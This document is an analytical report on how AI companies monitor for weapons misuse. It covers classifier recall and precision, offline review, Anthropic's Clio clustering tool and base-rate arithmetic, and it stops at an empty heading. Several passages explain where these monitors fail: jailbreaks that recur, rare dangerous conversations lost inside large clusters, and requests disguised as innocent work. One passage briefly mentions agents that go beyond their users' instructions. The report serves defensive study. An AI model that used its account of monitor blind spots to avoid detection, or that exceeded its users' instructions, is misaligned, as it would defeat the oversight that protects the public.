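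The reasoning monitor missed about 16 of every 100 harmful examples, and about 35 of every 100 flags were mistaken. These figures come from a test set that was not typical of ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately included borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Recall on plainer requests may well be higher. Precision in real use could be far lower, because genuine weapons requests are much rarer there than in the test. Multiplying the two stages' recall figures gives about 80%, but this is a poor estimate of how much dangerous content the whole system catches, because the stages were tested on different material.

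OpenAI's 2026 documents keep the two-stage design but give less information about its errors. The biological safeguards section of the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives no recall or precision. According to OpenAI, expert testers with sustained effort could make the model itself fail, but the reasoning monitor identified the most important jailbreaks. The final version blocked every high-severity jailbreak that the testers had found and OpenAI had verified. This is reassuring about those jailbreaks, but recall also depends on any that the testers didn't find.

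By September 2026, OpenAI had added classifiers that work on activations, much like Anthropic's probes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that if the activations suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply for a separate check, then resumes or blocks it. The company used this process for its higher-risk cases. It tested the monitors on borderline examples from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet observed. OpenAI judged the reasoning monitor comparable to the one for GPT-5.5, but outsiders cannot tell from that comparison how many cases either monitor misses.

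### Independent tests on biology requests

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has measured both kinds of error in OpenAI's safeguards. Its BioTIER test contains requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse and benign ones that a model should answer. OpenAI published the results for two models in the GPT-6 Astra card.

Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got an answer therefore fell by about half. But Astra also refused 4.7% of the benign biology requests, compared with 1% for Sol. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how many harmless questions a company receives for each dangerous one.

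BioTIER counts complete blocks and replies that do not really answer the question, but a reply outside both groups may still contain little of use to an attacker, so the 17.1% may overstate how often Astra gave dangerous help. SecureBio noted when testing Sol that such replies varied considerably in risk. The test also covered a set of safeguards together, so it does not show whether the model or a classifier was responsible for a particular mistake.

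In OpenAI's own tests of the models' refusals, without the monitors, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the severe biology requests, up from 94.3% for Sol. Much of the difference from SecureBio's 82.9% could come from the choice of questions and from what each organisation counts as a failure. Like SecureBio, however, OpenAI found that wrongful refusals of benign requests increased, in its case from 1.1% to 2.2%.

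How much a missed request matters also depends on what the model could contribute. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests run with OpenAI's biological filters off to examine the model's abilities more fully. The testers found Sol highly capable on all of their biology benchmarks. These results suggest that a filter failure could have serious consequences, though they don't measure how often the filters fail.

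### What a later review adds

Offline monitoring has no deadline, so it can use a larger model and spend several minutes on one conversation. It can also examine the whole conversation. OpenAI says that in cases of self-harm and violence, often no single message reveals a harmful purpose, but the wider conversation may. The same should apply when someone spreads a weapons project over many ordinary-looking questions about laboratory work.

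A company that has kept records of past conversations can search them when it learns something new. If a tester reports a jailbreak in June, for example, a real-time classifier can block it from then on, but only a search of earlier conversations can show whether anyone was using it in May.

Anthropic planned to use offline monitoring in much this way. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, the company proposed using it to find jailbreaks that people were using in practice and to measure how often they discovered new ones. It also argued that offline classifiers could outperform real-time ones. But in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had emphasized offline monitoring less because it had not found it "actionable enough to prioritize".

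That brief explanation doesn't specify the difficulty. The monitoring may have produced more flags than the staff could follow up, or Anthropic may have been learning about jailbreaks more easily by other means. It pays outside researchers who report jailbreaks and hires firms to search criminal marketplaces for them.

Those alternatives can find a jailbreak that someone reports, sells or discusses, but a person who discovers one and keeps it secret may leave evidence only in their own conversations. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, saying that its searches of private online spaces had found no jailbreak that worked across most weapons questions and that it could not tell whether none existed or the searchers had failed to get into the right places.

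The five biology cases from September 2026 are evidence that reviewing conversations afterwards can be worth the effort, but they do not show that Anthropic has revived its earlier plan. Anthropic was investigating particular accounts and institutions, which is a much smaller task than running a second classifier over everyone's conversations to find jailbreaks.

OpenAI still listed offline detection among its safeguards for Astra in September 2026. It also runs a system that falls between real-time and offline review, although its purpose is to catch AI agents that go beyond their users' instructions. The system examines an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can pause the conversation if it detects something serious. OpenAI warns that the agent may take a harmful action before the system pauses it.

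Some software sends requests to Astra without a lasting identifier for the conversation, so OpenAI can monitor each request but its system cannot join the requests into a complete history. A review that looked for weapons work across a whole project would face the same obstacle.

### Blocking an answer or investigating a person

A company can use the same classifier score to block an answer or to open an investigation, and there is no reason why both should have the same threshold. A simple way to see this is to let *p* be the probability that a request is truly harmful, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when

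*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose blocking a harmful answer does 99 times as much good as blocking a harmless one does harm. The company should then block any answer with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Investigating a user takes up staff time and exposes private conversations. If an investigation brought the same benefit but did ten times as much harm as a wrongful block when the user was innocent, the threshold would rise to about 9%.

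But investigating probably has a larger benefit than blocking, because it may end a whole project rather than withhold one answer. That pushes the threshold for investigating back down. Nobody has reliable values for *B* and *C* for a biological weapon, but the formula is still useful because it shows that the right threshold depends on what the company will do with the flag as well as on the classifier's accuracy.

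OpenAI expects that someone using its models to build a biological weapon would have to keep asking for help over weeks or months, and Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over a similar period. A classifier has to catch every useful answer to deny such a person all help, but one flag may be enough to start an investigation. If a classifier caught 80% of harmful answers and a user sought ten, two would get through on average. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of it missing all ten would be about one in ten million.

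In reality, the mistakes are not independent. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier once will probably do so again, so all ten answers may get through. This is a good reason for a later review to use a different model or different information from the real-time check, since a review that misses the same attacks adds very little.

An investigation can also lead to measures short of a ban. For cyber risks, OpenAI may watch an account more closely, block a wider range of its requests or invite the user to apply for vetted access. Astra has a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, under which it refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally accept. The threshold can therefore differ between users, and most do not face the strictest one. OpenAI still calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool" in dual-use fields, because its cyber monitors may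 also flag valuable defensive work.

There is little published evidence on how well companies identify dangerous accounts. While testing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI sent two days of its testers' traffic through the normal enforcement process. The system placed every active tester in the queue for high-risk review, and staff banned them all. This shows that the process can work from start to finish, but the test was easy because the testers were repeatedly trying to obtain prohibited biological information. A real attacker would have good reason to mix such requests with ordinary work.

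An investigation is also less useful if the attacker needs the model only briefly. Anthropic accepts that someone might obtain a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without returning. Only a real-time block could withhold the plan in that case. A review the next day might still identify the person before they acquired the materials, but banning the account would no longer achieve much, so the company would need help from the police.

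## How Clio groups conversations and what it can find

Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping and summarising conversations, can help analysts find abuse that no classifier was built to catch. But because it looks for what many conversations have in common, it is poorly suited to finding one person working on a weapon.

### From conversations to groups

A Clio run usually begins with a random sample of conversations. Analysts can narrow the sample by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether it concerns US politics. Anthropic's 2024 paper on Clio describes the steps that follow.

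For each conversation, Clio first records several attributes, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary code can count the messages. A language model identifies the language and summarizes the user's request in at most two sentences. For the grant application about a virus adapting to a new host, the summary might be "The user asked for help writing a funding proposal about viral adaptation". Anthropic instructs the model to leave out names and other personal details but to be specific about harmful requests.

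Another model then turns the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The numbers act as coordinates, and summaries with similar meanings are close together even if they share few words. For example, "fix a broken dishwasher" should be close to "repair a leaking washing machine".

Clio sorts these positions into groups with k-means, a standard method in which the analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*. The computer places *k* centres among the positions and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between the conversations and their centres. K-means puts every conversation in a group, even if it fits none of them well. Anthropic found that types of conversation blend into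 one another, so the borders between groups are partly arbitrary.

A more capable model names and describes each group. It reads 50 summaries chosen at random from the group and 50 from just outside it, so that the name distinguishes the group from neighbouring groups. The name can have at most ten words and should reflect most of the group's summaries. The grant application might be in a group called "Help write and revise scientific grant proposals".

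A large sample can produce thousands of groups, which is too many to read, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It gives a model about 40 neighbouring groups at a time, and the model proposes broader categories. The model then removes duplicate categories, assigns each group to the best match and renames the categories to fit their contents. Clio repeats this until the top level has few enough categories. In Anthropic's worked example, 100,000 conversations form 1,000 groups, then 100 categories, then 10.

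Analysts explore the result as a tree or a map. They can colour the map by language, the share of requests that Claude refused or a safety score, and see how a group has changed over time.

For general research, Clio hides small groups and removes private details, although *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes ways to extract private information from its results. Anthropic's privacy pages confirm that its safety systems use a different version. That version keeps small groups, and a few authorised staff can trace a result back to an account. The research version would discard a group made up of one suspicious user before anyone saw it.

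Clio is cheap to run. Anthropic estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations of average length at 2024 prices. At that rate, 100 million would cost about $49,000. Long sessions with AI agents would cost more.

### What the tests measured

To test the whole process, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages, starting from 20 broad topics such as financial planning. Clio grouped the conversations without being given their topics and then assigned each group to one of the 20 topics. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

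Anthropic repeated the test with 19,488 conversations on 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, and accuracy fell to 84%, which is the more relevant figure for a company looking for misuse. Anthropic thinks part of the drop came from Claude's reluctance to deal with these topics, which affected the analysis and made the test conversations worse. Some of the topics also overlapped.

Staff also checked individual steps by hand, using real conversations. Roughly half came from random traffic and the rest from conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged.

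| What the test checked | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that were accurate | 93% | 98% |
| Group names that were accurate | 99% | 96% |
| Names of broader categories that were accurate | 95% | 99% |
| Synthetic conversations placed under the right topic | 94% | 84% |

Most of the faulty summaries came from long conversations on several subjects, where the model left out some requests. It usually kept the more harmful ones, which is preferable for monitoring. Incorrect names for flagged groups were usually too general about the type of harm. This could matter in biology, where a name like "Answer advanced virology questions" would not help an analyst decide which group to open.

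The synthetic test is weak evidence of how well Clio finds rare misuse. Each of its 20 topics had nearly 1,000 conversations on average, whereas a real sample might contain one weapons project or none. None of the invented users was trying to avoid detection. Clio also had the list of broad topics for the final step, which nobody looking for something unexpected would have. Anthropic also ran Clio without the list and judged the results sensible, but they were less tidy. For example, many questions about geopolitics ended up in a category that also covered fixing computer problems. A more relevant test would hide a handful of realistic weapons conversations in a large sample of ordinary traffic and count how many the analysts found.

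*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies using Clio. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A researcher wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and the researcher saw only the resulting categories and their percentages.

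The results depended heavily on how researchers worded their questions. A poorly worded question could produce misleading categories, and this was hard to notice because the researchers could not read the conversations. The teams therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there still gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

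Anthropic's safety staff are in a better position because they can open the conversations in a suspicious group. But they have no particular reason to open a group that looks harmless, so a badly worded question could cause them to miss misuse too.

Several categories in the pilot also described people breaking Anthropic's rules, and the company passed these to its safety team. Anthropic altered or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study. It renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

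Researchers have also analysed conversations with other companies' assistants. Anthropic cites 2024 work by Siddharth Suri and colleagues, who identified 25 broad types of use in 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It also cites Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who drew 66 common uses from 10,000 ChatGPT conversations for a study of bias. Both projects resemble Clio's use for research, but neither was a system for finding abuse.

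### The abuse that Clio has found

The cases Anthropic has published all involve large numbers of similar conversations. In the search-engine spam case, many accounts asked Claude for keywords on the same topic. In another, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic prohibits such content but does not generally remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. Clio also revealed heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

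Several of these operations varied their text enough to evade a search for matching strings. Clio still grouped the conversations because it compares meanings. In each case, Clio supplied only the lead, and designated staff then read conversations and examined the accounts. Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone based on the group their conversations fall into.

Anthropic has also used Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse. After releasing a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations involving the feature. The results helped the company adjust its safeguards and act against some accounts, though the paper does not describe what those users had done.

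Before the 2024 US general election, analysts selected conversations that were even loosely about US politics and ran Clio on them. Many of the groups it produced were harmless, such as requests to explain how the political system works. Others led to further runs, some manual review and some bans. Most of the activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules forbid, such as writing campaign material. This is mildly reassuring about the election, but Anthropic accepts that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

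Spammers and resellers need high volume, which creates a pattern that Clio can find, but a person developing a weapon may need only a few dozen good answers. Clio may still help analysts find low-volume activity indirectly. The reseller relay in the orthopoxvirus case carried the kind of heavy traffic that Clio has exposed before. An analyst who noticed the relay could have found the grant application inside it, though Anthropic's published account of the case does not credit Clio.

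### Comparing groups with classifier flags

Clio can also show where classifiers go wrong. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each of 500,000 sampled conversations was, from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (explicit threats or illegal activity). Anthropic then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that safety classifiers had flagged.

The correlation between the groups' concern scores and flag rates was *r* = 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 would mean no such relationship. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so differences in concern score account for roughly half of the variation in flag rates between groups. The groups where the two measures disagreed were the useful ones because they pointed to possible mistakes.

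Some groups had many flags but low concern scores, including programming questions related to security and conversations about choosing a profile picture, as well as the CVs and the Dungeons & Dragons statistics. Others had high scores but too few flags, including the missed translations, which were of sexually explicit material. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Even when a conversation was not flagged, Claude may have refused the request.

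For this comparison, Anthropic treated the concern score as the correct answer. Its main evidence for doing so was a correlation of 0.84 between staff and model rankings of 200 conversations. That is good agreement, but existing safety tools had already flagged half of those conversations. If someone disguised a weapons request well enough to fool both the classifier and the scoring model, the comparison would show the two agreeing that it was harmless.

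### How a rare case disappears

Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its paper, which describes Clio as "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns" and gives a single example of extreme misuse as an illustration.

A simple calculation shows why. Take a group of 2,000 conversations in which ten have a concern score of 5 and the rest average 1.2. The group's average is

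(10 × 5 + 1,990 × 1.2) / 2,000 ≈ 1.22.

Without the ten dangerous conversations, the group's average concern score would be 1.20. An analyst comparing hundreds of groups would have no reason to open this one. Anthropic's published chart of concern scores omits groups below 1.75 for clarity. This group would appear only if about 290 of its 2,000 conversations scored 5.

The group's name probably wouldn't help either. If the model reads 50 of the 2,000 summaries, it has only about a 22% chance of seeing any of the ten. Even if it does, it is instructed to choose a name that fits most of the group.

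K-means is also unlikely to separate the ten conversations from the rest. It reduces the total squared distance between conversations and their cluster centres, and giving ten conversations their own centre hardly changes that total unless they are very far from everything else. Splitting a large group about web development in two would usually reduce it more.

Analysts can ask for more, smaller groups. If all ten conversations were in a group of 100, its average would be 1.58, which is easier to notice. But the ten might be scattered across several groups, and there would be 20 times as many groups to inspect. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because they could reveal how much coordinated activity someone can carry out without forming a separate group. One careful person's activity would probably be well below that level for any value of *k*.

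The example also favours Clio by assuming that the model rated all ten conversations as extremely concerning. The model might have given the influenza researcher's requests for help with data analysis a 1 or a 2. The scores would then not reflect the danger, and no way of grouping the conversations would correct them.

### Adapting the method to rare misuse

Analysts could ignore the averages and list every conversation that scores 5, which would have found the ten in the example. This method uses the scoring model as an ordinary classifier, so it has the usual misses and false alarms, and the groups add almost nothing.

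**Grouping only selected traffic** makes better use of Clio. If a screening question about pathogens reduced the group from 2,000 conversations to 50 and kept all ten dangerous ones, the average would rise to 1.96. Anthropic has already grouped flagged conversations to look for false positives. This could also help human reviewers, who could deal with a hundred near-identical homework questions together and spend more time on the rest of their queue.

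The drawback is that analysts see only the conversations that pass the first filter. A filter that selects every conversation about pathogens will miss fewer dangerous cases than one that selects only conversations that seem dangerous. Either could miss a user who describes the work as something else, such as brewing or fermentation. Filtering also makes unexpected kinds of misuse harder to find.

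A company can instead select traffic by who sent it. Anthropic did this when it searched for activity linked to adversarial state institutions, and it found few enough research efforts for people to examine one by one. Among the cases with potential for harm, Claude's help ranged from organising documents to real assistance with research. Anthropic does not name the tool it used for this search. The approach could work well for institutions a company already has reason to watch, but it would not find someone working alone at home.

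**Ranking outliers** finds the conversations farthest from the centre of any group. Unusual conversations are not necessarily dangerous, and the top of the list would probably contain invented languages, obscure hobbies and garbled text. Dangerous work can also look typical. A request to check the statistics in an animal experiment would be grouped with thousands of similar requests from students and scientists, and a summary without names might omit the one detail that made the request worrying.

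Anthropic warns that its embeddings and k-means can handle rare topics badly, so distance from a group's centre may be least reliable for the conversations that matter most here. Some other methods, such as HDBSCAN, can leave isolated points outside every group. Anthropic tried HDBSCAN when building its hierarchy and preferred its own approach for organising groups, but the 2024 paper reports no test of either method for finding dangerous outliers.

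**Changes over time** are easier to detect in small groups. If a group normally receives 2,000 conversations a week, random variation would often move the total by about 45 (the square root of 2,000), so ten extra conversations would go unnoticed. In a group that normally receives five, ten more would be obvious. Analysts would therefore do best to track small, specific groups and keep their definitions fixed from week to week.

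Even a clear increase may have an innocent cause, such as an mpox outbreak or the start of a university course. Tracking trends is more useful for spotting a jailbreak that has started to spread, since many people may copy the same method within days, but it would miss a method that one person keeps private.

**Using groups to find gaps in classifiers** is the most promising of these options because it doesn't require any weapons case in the data. Anthropic learned that its classifiers were weak on translated material because large numbers of people asked for translations of explicit content. Someone seeking help with a weapon might exploit a similar weakness. Anthropic can test its weapons classifiers for the same fault and repair them, and those classifiers can check every exchange. This works only for weaknesses that ordinary rule-breakers also run into, so Clio would not reveal a gap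 that only one weapons developer had found.

The remaining option is to group conversations by user instead of by topic. A person who asks 40 separate questions about a project might appear in a dozen of Clio's groups, with nothing to show that the questions belong together. Hierarchical summarisation, which Sumers and colleagues developed for computer use, allows them to be reviewed together. It condenses each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. A model can then read hundreds of these summaries at once and write a report on the user's activity, citing particular exchanges for a human reviewer to check.

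The instructions describe known harms but also tell the model to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its list of harms did not cover. Sumers and colleagues write that, apart from known testers, the worst behaviour they had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam, so the attempted purchases probably came from testers. The flags are still evidence that the system can detect a serious, unlisted harm from a single user.

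Staff compared the summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine whether harm was involved. Sumers and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of the harm ratings for whole patterns of use but did not publish those figures, which would be more informative. In February 2025 they were extending the method to advanced cyber threats and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so that specialists could review how people were using Claude in those fields.

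However, a report on one user draws on a single account, so it would cover only part of a project if the person used several accounts. If the account were a reseller relay, the report would mix the work of many unrelated people.

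## The base-rate problem in screening for weapons intent

People trying to build weapons are probably a tiny fraction of any AI model's users, so even a very accurate detector will mostly flag harmless people. This is true whether a company examines single messages, groups of conversations or a user's whole history. Combining different checks can reduce these false alarms, but how much depends heavily on whether the checks make the same mistakes.

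### From base rate to precision

Suppose a detector screens *N* conversations. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. There are *N* × *b* harmful conversations, and the detector flags *N* × *b* × *r* of them. It also flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of the harmless ones. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

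Suppose 10 out of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. On average, it flags 9.5 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 9.5 / 10,009.5, or about 0.1%, and a reviewer would open about 1,050 flagged conversations for each harmful one.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is not unrealistically high for this purpose, since Anthropic's most efficient published system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

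Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught all ten harmful conversations would still have a precision of about 0.1%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million, roughly the base rate. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure, since a detector that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9999% of conversations correctly.

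### Adding a second check

A second check could examine only the flagged conversations. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, precision rises to about 8%. If it keeps 20% of the false ones instead, precision is only about 0.4%.

| | Harmful conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
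| After the classifier | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| After a second check that keeps 1% of false flags | 8.55 | 100 | 8% |
| After a second check that keeps 20% of false flags | 8.55 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

Even with a precision of only 8%, the better second check makes the work manageable. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing 10,000 flags would take about 1,670 hours, or a month's work for roughly ten full-time reviewers. The 109 flags left after the second check would take about 18 hours. If the 10 million conversations were one day's traffic, the company would need more than 200 reviewers without the second check and two or three with it.

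The second check also misses some harmful conversations, so overall recall falls from 95% to 85.5%. A third check with the same error rates would raise precision to about 88% but reduce recall to 77%.

The difference between 1% and 20% comes from which conversations the second check judges. In a test on ordinary traffic, the check might wrongly keep only 1% of harmless conversations, because most of them are about recipes, essays or computer code. But the classifier has already removed nearly all of those. Many of the harmless conversations it flagged would be genuine biology questions, such as how a virus enters human cells, and the second check may well keep them for the same reason the classifier flagged them.

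A company therefore needs to measure the second check's error rate on the cases the classifier gets wrong. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* for analysing false positives as closely as true positives. An AI company could use that analysis to find which biology questions both checks wrongly flag.

### Computer break-ins and terrorist suspects

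Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small network with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. It assumes two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If every ten records count as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are hostile.

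Axelsson calculated that if a detector caught every attempt and gave a false alarm for only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of attempts, that share would fall to 58%. But if it caught every attempt and gave a false alarm for 1 in 1,000 harmless events, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

He worried about how the person receiving the alarms would react. He knew of no experiments with security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. An AI company's reviewer who has dismissed 1,000 flags in a row may read the next one less carefully.

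Axelsson also compared published test results for real detectors with the false alarm rate his example required. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times higher, though some that looked for known signs of attack came close to the required rate. In one large evaluation, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors.

After the September 11 attacks, *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) made a similar argument about searching records of purchases, travel and communications for signs of terrorism. A system with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 3 million people in a population of 300 million. The paper added that past attacks were too few and too different from one another to provide a reliable pattern. Banks, by contrast, can learn from thousands of known fraud cases every year.

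Jonas and Harper give the example of Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, who searched for possible terrorists in the days after the September 11 attacks. His criteria included ethnicity and religion. He listed 1,200 people as the biggest threats, and five of them were among the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper consider this a failure because more than 99% of the list was wrong, even though Asher already knew about the attackers.

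Still, five out of 1,200 is about 0.4%, which is more than 60,000 times the hijackers' share of the US population. A list like that could help investigators decide where to start, but it would be a terrible basis for arrests. The list would probably have been much less accurate if Asher had drawn it up before the attacks.

Jonas and Harper preferred to start with known suspects and follow their connections. The US authorities already knew about two of the September 11 hijackers, and others in the group had shared addresses, telephone numbers and credit cards.

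Taipale (2007) replied to them in testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. He accepted the arithmetic and gave a similar example, in which a 99.9% accurate classifier searching for 3,000 people among 300 million produced about 100 false positives for every true positive. But he rejected the assumptions that a single classifier would screen everyone once and that everyone it flagged would suffer serious consequences. He argued that a well-designed system would start with a higher-risk group, screen it in stages, and follow connections from confirmed cases to find people whom earlier stages had missed.

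Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, simulated a system of this kind. They found that it could be much more accurate than a single pass and use far less data in its later stages. But they described their model as extremely simple, and a simulation cannot establish how often real checks would make the same mistakes.

The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) was more pessimistic, warning that even well-managed programmes would probably produce significant rates of false positives. The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report Data Mining Won't Find the Terrorists* (2008) quotes the report's conclusion that automated identification of terrorists "is neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

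### What carries over to AI conversations

The problem of rarity applies fully to AI monitoring. The hypothetical base rate of one in a million is 20 times lower than the one Axelsson used, so an AI company would need an even lower false positive rate to reach the same precision.

AI companies have better evidence in one respect than a government searching travel and shopping records. The government has to infer a plot from activities that are nearly always innocent, while an AI company can read the request for help itself. A user asking how to evade the screening of DNA orders is much stronger evidence than a plane ticket. This advantage is largest for plainly prohibited requests and much smaller for dual-use research.

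The shortage of past attacks is also less of an obstacle, because companies can train classifiers on invented requests. Taipale similarly proposed detecting terrorism using patterns drawn from simulated attacks and from preparatory steps such as identity theft or acquiring weapons. But a real attacker may not behave like the people who wrote the examples.

Following connections between people may be less useful, at least against someone working alone. Taipale argued that attacks large enough to threaten national security generally still needed some organisation, which gives investigators a network to find. If an AI model can supply knowledge that would once have come from other members of a group, there may be no such network to find. Connections between accounts still help when one person uses several accounts, or when investigators find a reseller relay.

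### Combining flags by account

Axelsson acknowledged that his results depended on the unit of analysis, which he had set at ten log records. An AI company can similarly choose to analyze messages, conversations, accounts or whole projects, and choosing well can greatly improve its precision.

Imagine that the 10 million conversations come from 100,000 accounts with 100 conversations each, and that all ten harmful conversations belong to one account. The base rate is now 1 in 100,000 accounts instead of 1 in a million conversations. Also assume that every harmless conversation has the same 0.1% chance of a false flag, regardless of who wrote it or whether the detector has flagged the account before. The company can then wait until an account has several flags before reviewing it.

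| Flags required | Innocent accounts selected, on average | Share of selected accounts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 460 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 15 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 73% |

The harmful account would almost certainly reach four flags, because the detector catches 9.5 of its ten harmful conversations on average. Few innocent accounts would reach four by chance. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same problem in computer security, where acting on every signal is costly but ignoring them all makes the system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

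If its errors are independent, the detector can work even with poor recall. A company could rank queries by how suspicious they looked and have people review only the top 0.01% to 1%, depending on how many reviewers it could afford. Suppose it runs a separate service for biology and reviews the top 0.1% of queries there, and a weapons developer needs answers to 100 dangerous queries. If each of those queries has only a 5% chance of being in the top 0.1%, the chance that at least one reaches a reviewer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

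This result depends heavily on its assumptions. A developer who needed only ten answers would have about a 60% chance of avoiding review. If 200 people each attempted a project needing 100 answers, an average of about one would avoid review. The company could respond to a rise in serious cases by paying for more reviews or closing the service, provided it noticed the rise in time. The estimate also assumes that errors are independent, so it would not hold for a jailbreak that worked every time.

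Innocent users' flags are not independent either. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 accounts belong to virologists. Each has 50 conversations about work, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of those conversations and no others. The total is still 10,000 false flags, or an overall false positive rate of 0.1%. But each virologist now has ten flags on average, slightly more than the weapons developer.

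The four-flag rule would select about 994 virologists along with the one weapons developer, so precision would be back at 0.1%. A stricter rule requiring ten flags would still select more than half of the virologists, and it would miss the weapons developer about 40% of the time.

One critic, a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, estimated that monthly screening with a 0.1% error rate could wrongly identify as many as 3 million Americans a year. Jensen and colleagues noticed that this estimate assumed errors were largely independent from month to month. If the system tends to repeat its mistakes, it will wrongly identify fewer people in total but flag them repeatedly.

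Grouping flags by account still saves work, because reviewers have about 1,000 virologists to consider instead of 10,000 separate flags. One careful review might also explain all of a virologist's flags, so reviewers wouldn't have to repeat the work next month. The company could then compare the virologist's new requests with their earlier ones, or with those of other virologists, instead of with the average user's. A sudden interest in buying restricted materials without an employer's knowledge would be more informative than another question about viral proteins. However, reviewers may pay too little attention to an account they have already cleared.

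### How far severe harm justifies more reviews

A company may reasonably accept very low precision when the harm it wants to prevent is catastrophic. At $50 per review, checking all 10,000 flags would cost about $500,000, or $53,000 for every harmful conversation found. Even if only one in 1,000 of those conversations would otherwise have led to an attack, and review stopped every such attack, the cost would be about $53 million per attack prevented, which is small compared with the cost of a pandemic.

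The argument is sound on cost, but it depends on the reviewer recognising the harmful conversation, and reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly judge 1% of the harmless ones to be dangerous, 8% of the conversations they pass to investigators will be harmful, the same precision as in the earlier example. Reviewers who fear missing a catastrophe might also pass on more of the doubtful cases, which would reduce precision further.

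Reviews also harm the people whose conversations the company reads. The National Research Council described terrorism and a disproportionate response to it as separate, serious threats to society. The severity of a possible attack can justify many reviews, but it does not make any one accusation more likely to be true.

Blocking an answer by mistake does less harm than wrongly accusing someone. Jonas and Harper made a similar comparison between terrorism investigations and direct marketing, where more than 90% of the people who receive an advertisement may ignore it. Each such mistake costs the company perhaps a dollar and wastes a moment of the recipient's time.

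In the invented example, blocking every flagged conversation would affect only one harmless conversation in 1,000. If those blocks were spread evenly among users, few people would mind much. But if they all affected the 1,000 virologists, each would lose a fifth of their conversations about work, and some would probably move to a less restrictive model.

Taipale proposed a rule between these extremes, under which a match could lead to further screening but could not by itself prove guilt or automatically have serious consequences. An AI company could apply it by blocking the answer at once and requiring more evidence before banning or reporting the user, though the virologists would still have answers blocked.

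### What an AI reviewer changes

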